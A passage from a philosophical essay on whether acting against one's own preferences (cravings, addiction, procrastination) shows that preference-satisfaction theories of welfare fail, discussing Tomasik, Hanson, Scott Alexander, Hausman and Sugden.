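The theory has trouble with a smoker who feels a powerful pull towards a cigarette but expects hardly any enjoyment from it, which can happen on Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction. If the pull is enough for genuine attraction, it is unclear why Parfit's drug doesn't benefit its users, since their desire for it is extremely strong. If attraction requires looking forward to its object with pleasure, the smoker's craving doesn't count, but the theory is then close to one on which pleasure is what matters. Fanciullo's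 *On Sense and Preference* defends a similar view about preferences and leaves open whether it amounts to a theory of that kind.

Fanciullo adds that no single kind of preference meets both of economists' requirements, which are that people's choices reveal it and that satisfying it benefits them. People always choose what they prefer in the behavioural sense, but getting it may not benefit them. Given a choice between ten and twenty minutes of torture, they would choose ten, though the ten minutes would not benefit them. Getting what genuinely attracts them does seem to benefit them, but they often choose things that don't attract them, such as going to the dentist or to early meetings, so their choices are poor evidence of what does.

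*Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* suggests that a desire counts toward a person's welfare if something about its object appeals to them. A thirty-year-old woman may not find a pension attractive in itself, but she might like the thought of not having to work at seventy. Her desire for a pension would then matter to her welfare now as well as later.

### Elections inside the brain

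Heathwood leaves out desires that lack attraction, whereas Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in humans and animals, would count conflicting impulses even when they lose. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik 2006) compares a decision to an election among the many parts of a brain. If 55 per cent of the votes are for staying up to answer a comment online and 45 per cent are for going to bed, the person stays up, but the preference is weak because it wins by only 10 points. The preference for pulling a hand out of scalding water is much stronger, because it wins by a landslide on a very high turnout.

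If an agent's behaviour reflects the balance of its competing preferences, it makes no difference whether we count the overridden preferences separately or look only at the net result. It does matter if the behaviour doesn't reflect that balance. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind in which a signal is reversed on its way from the emotional centre to the part that controls action, so that the mind pursues whatever makes it suffer. Its behaviour suggests that it prefers suffering, but Tomasik would go by the emotional centre and stop the suffering.

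The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod because of laser stimulation may be a real example. If their behaviour showed what was good for them, every shock they took benefited them, which is hard to believe.

An override would then be like an election with the wrong winner, but someone has to decide which votes are valid. Tomasik says we might respect the parts of a brain that overrule its feelings of pleasure and pain, depending on whether they look like genuine voters or "voter fraud". A craving looks fraudulent given the evidence that drug cues can drive "wanting" far beyond liking. But someone who thinks the woman loves smoking could say the same of her sense of duty, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Tomasik himself thinks liking should prevail over wanting, and expects that most addicts would rather not have their cravings.

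Tomasik also sees a danger in taking the idea too far, which he calls *neural authoritarianism*. If your neurons would, on balance, accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but you refused, he would not have anyone kick you. If you agreed and your neurons were against it, he would be more inclined to forbid the kick. He has no general principle that explains the difference. His practical reasons for caution are better. Outsiders may read a person's brain less accurately than the person does, and rulers who are allowed to overrule people for their own good could abuse that power.

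### Siding with the conscious mind

Scott Alexander sided with the procrastinating student's conscious mind and would exclude the preferences of most other parts of the student. The economist Robin Hanson objected that people don't have to choose one side and should look for a compromise between the conflicting parts of themselves.

In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, Hanson compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which finds noble explanations for decisions the company made for profit. For example, people say they chose their profession to help others, when income and prestige explain the choice better. People who notice this about themselves can try harder to live up to their ideals, or can admit that they care less about them than they thought. Hanson expects honest people to rely more on the second option. If he is right, a doctor who got to help others, as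 she says she wants, but had no income or prestige could be missing much of what she cares about.

In a later post, Alexander answered that the unconscious, like a tornado, has tendencies but no preferences, so it makes no sense to negotiate with it. He proposed telling preferences from urges by imagining buttons that would satisfy a desire or remove it. A dieter with a cookie in front of him has only an urge to eat it, because he would not press a button that teleported a cookie from the shop into his stomach, but would happily press one that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut has a preference, because he would press a button that made him one and would refuse to press one that took away the ambition.

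A reader pointed out that heroin addicts invent new ways of getting heroin, which a blind tendency could not do, and Alexander conceded that his model was too simple. The test has another problem as a guide to what matters for welfare. Some patients on morphine report that they still feel their pain but no longer mind it, and most people in agony would press a button with that effect. By this test, their wish for the pain to stop would be a mere urge, like the dieter's. The buttons may show which goals people want to keep, but people can want to stop caring about something that matters a great deal to them.

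Conscious goals aren't always stable either. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* considers favouring the conscious part of a mind, but objects that the preferences we found there would depend on when we looked. On Sunday, the woman consciously wants to stay off cigarettes. If she consciously wants one on Tuesday, we can't decide which preference to satisfy just by favouring her conscious mind.

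Hanson's examples also differ from most overrides. People can value prestige and security on reflection once they stop being embarrassed about wanting them, whereas a smoker can admit her craving just as frankly and still see no value in it.

### Can an override express something that counts?

A cook picks up a hot pan, determined to carry it to the table, but her hand jerks open. The reflex involves no comparison of options, and in itself it deserves no more concern than a knee jerk. The pain that follows does matter, whether or not it affects what she does.

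Pain matters even to a creature that can't compare options. Tomasik imagines a universe containing only a mouse in pain. The mouse never thinks "I wish this would stop", but the pain still matters to it, and Tomasik would count that as an implicit preference. An account that recognised only considered rankings of options would have to treat this universe as no worse than an empty one.

Hunger, fear and craving can also hurt, so the volunteer, the man at the shed and the woman outside the bar all had something to gain by giving in. But each may already have taken that into account. In Loewenstein's terms, the desired value of food already allows for hunger, and only the excess over that value is an override. The volunteer had counted his suffering in full when he judged the diet worth it. If we also counted how strongly he was drawn to the bananas, we would be counting the same hunger twice.

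People do sometimes give their own suffering too little weight. A marathon runner with a broken bone in her foot may think that stopping would be weak, and limp to a halt in spite of herself. Her pain matters both because it hurts and because it is a sign of an injury she doesn't know about. On an informed account, she is better off for stopping, since she would have preferred to stop if she had known about the injury. The fire lieutenant's unease was also valuable as a sign of something he didn't know. The account can explain both cases without giving the impulse separate weight.

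Relief is a real benefit too, though sometimes an odd one. Each injection spares Parfit's addict pain, but only the addiction makes the injections necessary. Similarly, a cigarette may do the woman some good by ending her craving, but she would be no worse off if she had never had it.

### Alternatives to preference satisfaction

Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that preferences are only evidence of welfare and don't constitute it. People who know their options, judge them well and aim at their own benefit will tend to prefer what is good for them, whatever that is. On this view, the volunteer's preference for the diet is no evidence that the diet was good for him, because he wasn't aiming at his own benefit. The same is true of Bobby Sands's preference for his hunger strike.

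Hausman counts inertia, short-sightedness, akrasia and addiction as reasons not to rely on a person's preferences as a guide to their welfare. He accepts that people often fail to meet the conditions for relying on them. Fumagalli objects that an economist who can't rely on preferences in such cases needs some other idea of what is good for people. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough, such as that health, friends and enough to eat usually improve a life. These platitudes support the conclusion that the woman with the form would probably be better off with a pension, but they are less useful for the dying man who is glad to smoke, because they don't settle whether a few pleasant hours matter more to him than slightly better lungs.

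If welfare is experienced happiness, the five cases look much simpler. Darwin got a fright, the volunteer got some relief and then distress, and it doesn't matter which of them acted against a preference. This also fits the judgement that a month of quitting is a bad month. But people value things besides how they feel. Many would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them blissful illusions, and a monk may fast for two weeks because he thinks something matters more than his comfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can be happy despite being oppressed, and this view gives no reason to object.

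Happiness is no easier to measure. Researchers mostly rely on people's own reports, and Infante and colleagues point out that these also depend on context. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time, much as the hungry workers in Amsterdam gave extra weight to chocolate.

*Objective list* theories name things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as health, education and friendship. Cravings don't change what is on the list, so these theories count smoking as bad for a smoker whatever she chooses. But they also imply that something could be good for a person who would never care about it, however much they learned. Peter Railton called this "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". A hermit who has tried company and is content without it, for example, might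 deny that friendship belongs on the list.

Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, proposes that economists stop trying to measure how well people satisfy their preferences and instead ask how much opportunity people have to make whatever voluntary transactions they might want to make. Those wants don't have to be stable or consistent, so economists wouldn't need to decide what the students' mugs were really worth.

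Fanciullo objects that someone could have every opportunity and sleep through their whole life, and that this life would then count as going as well as a full one. The objection is serious if opportunity is meant to be what makes a life go well, but it matters less if Sugden's criterion is about what people could agree to ask of their institutions. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's aim as replacing the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which rests on agreement.

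Overrides raise another problem for Sugden, because people who take disulfiram or check into a locked clinic are trying to have fewer opportunities. He can reply that being able to buy the medicine is itself an opportunity, and that people who want to restrict their own choices should be free to. But the woman outside the bar hasn't done that, and on Tuesday evening she would be better off without the extra opportunity the packet gives her.

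### What the gap refutes

The gap between preference and action refutes the account on which people are better off whenever they get what they choose. That account depends on choices revealing preferences and on satisfied preferences making people better off. If someone can smoke while preferring not to, their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An economist can define preferences as choices, but then has no reason to think that satisfying them is good for the smoker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses unselfish preferences to raise a similar doubt about whether preferences can be strongly linked to both welfare and choice.

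Actual accounts remain defensible if preferences are evaluations, because they then imply that an override leaves a person worse off, as it usually seems to. Dickinson's watermelon, the slice of pizza and Parfit's drug are still problems for these accounts, but they would be even if nobody ever acted against a preference. The same is true of Loeb's, Rosati's and Sobel's objections to ideal accounts.

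For informed-preference accounts, the gap between what people want and what they do is mainly a practical problem. An employer can't tell from its records which employees want a pension, and a tobacco company's sales don't show how many of its customers would rather not have bought anything. Deadlines, offers of help and frank questions can provide evidence of these preferences, but it is expensive to collect.

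Even perfect evidence would leave some cases open. The woman with the form would probably have acted if she had known how long she would delay, so on an informed account we can conclude that the delay was bad for her. But a worker in Amsterdam who asks for an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at half past four already knows all about both snacks, and he prefers each at the time he asks for it. Unless there is a reason to trust his preference more at one hour than the other, an informed account doesn't determine which snack would be better for him.
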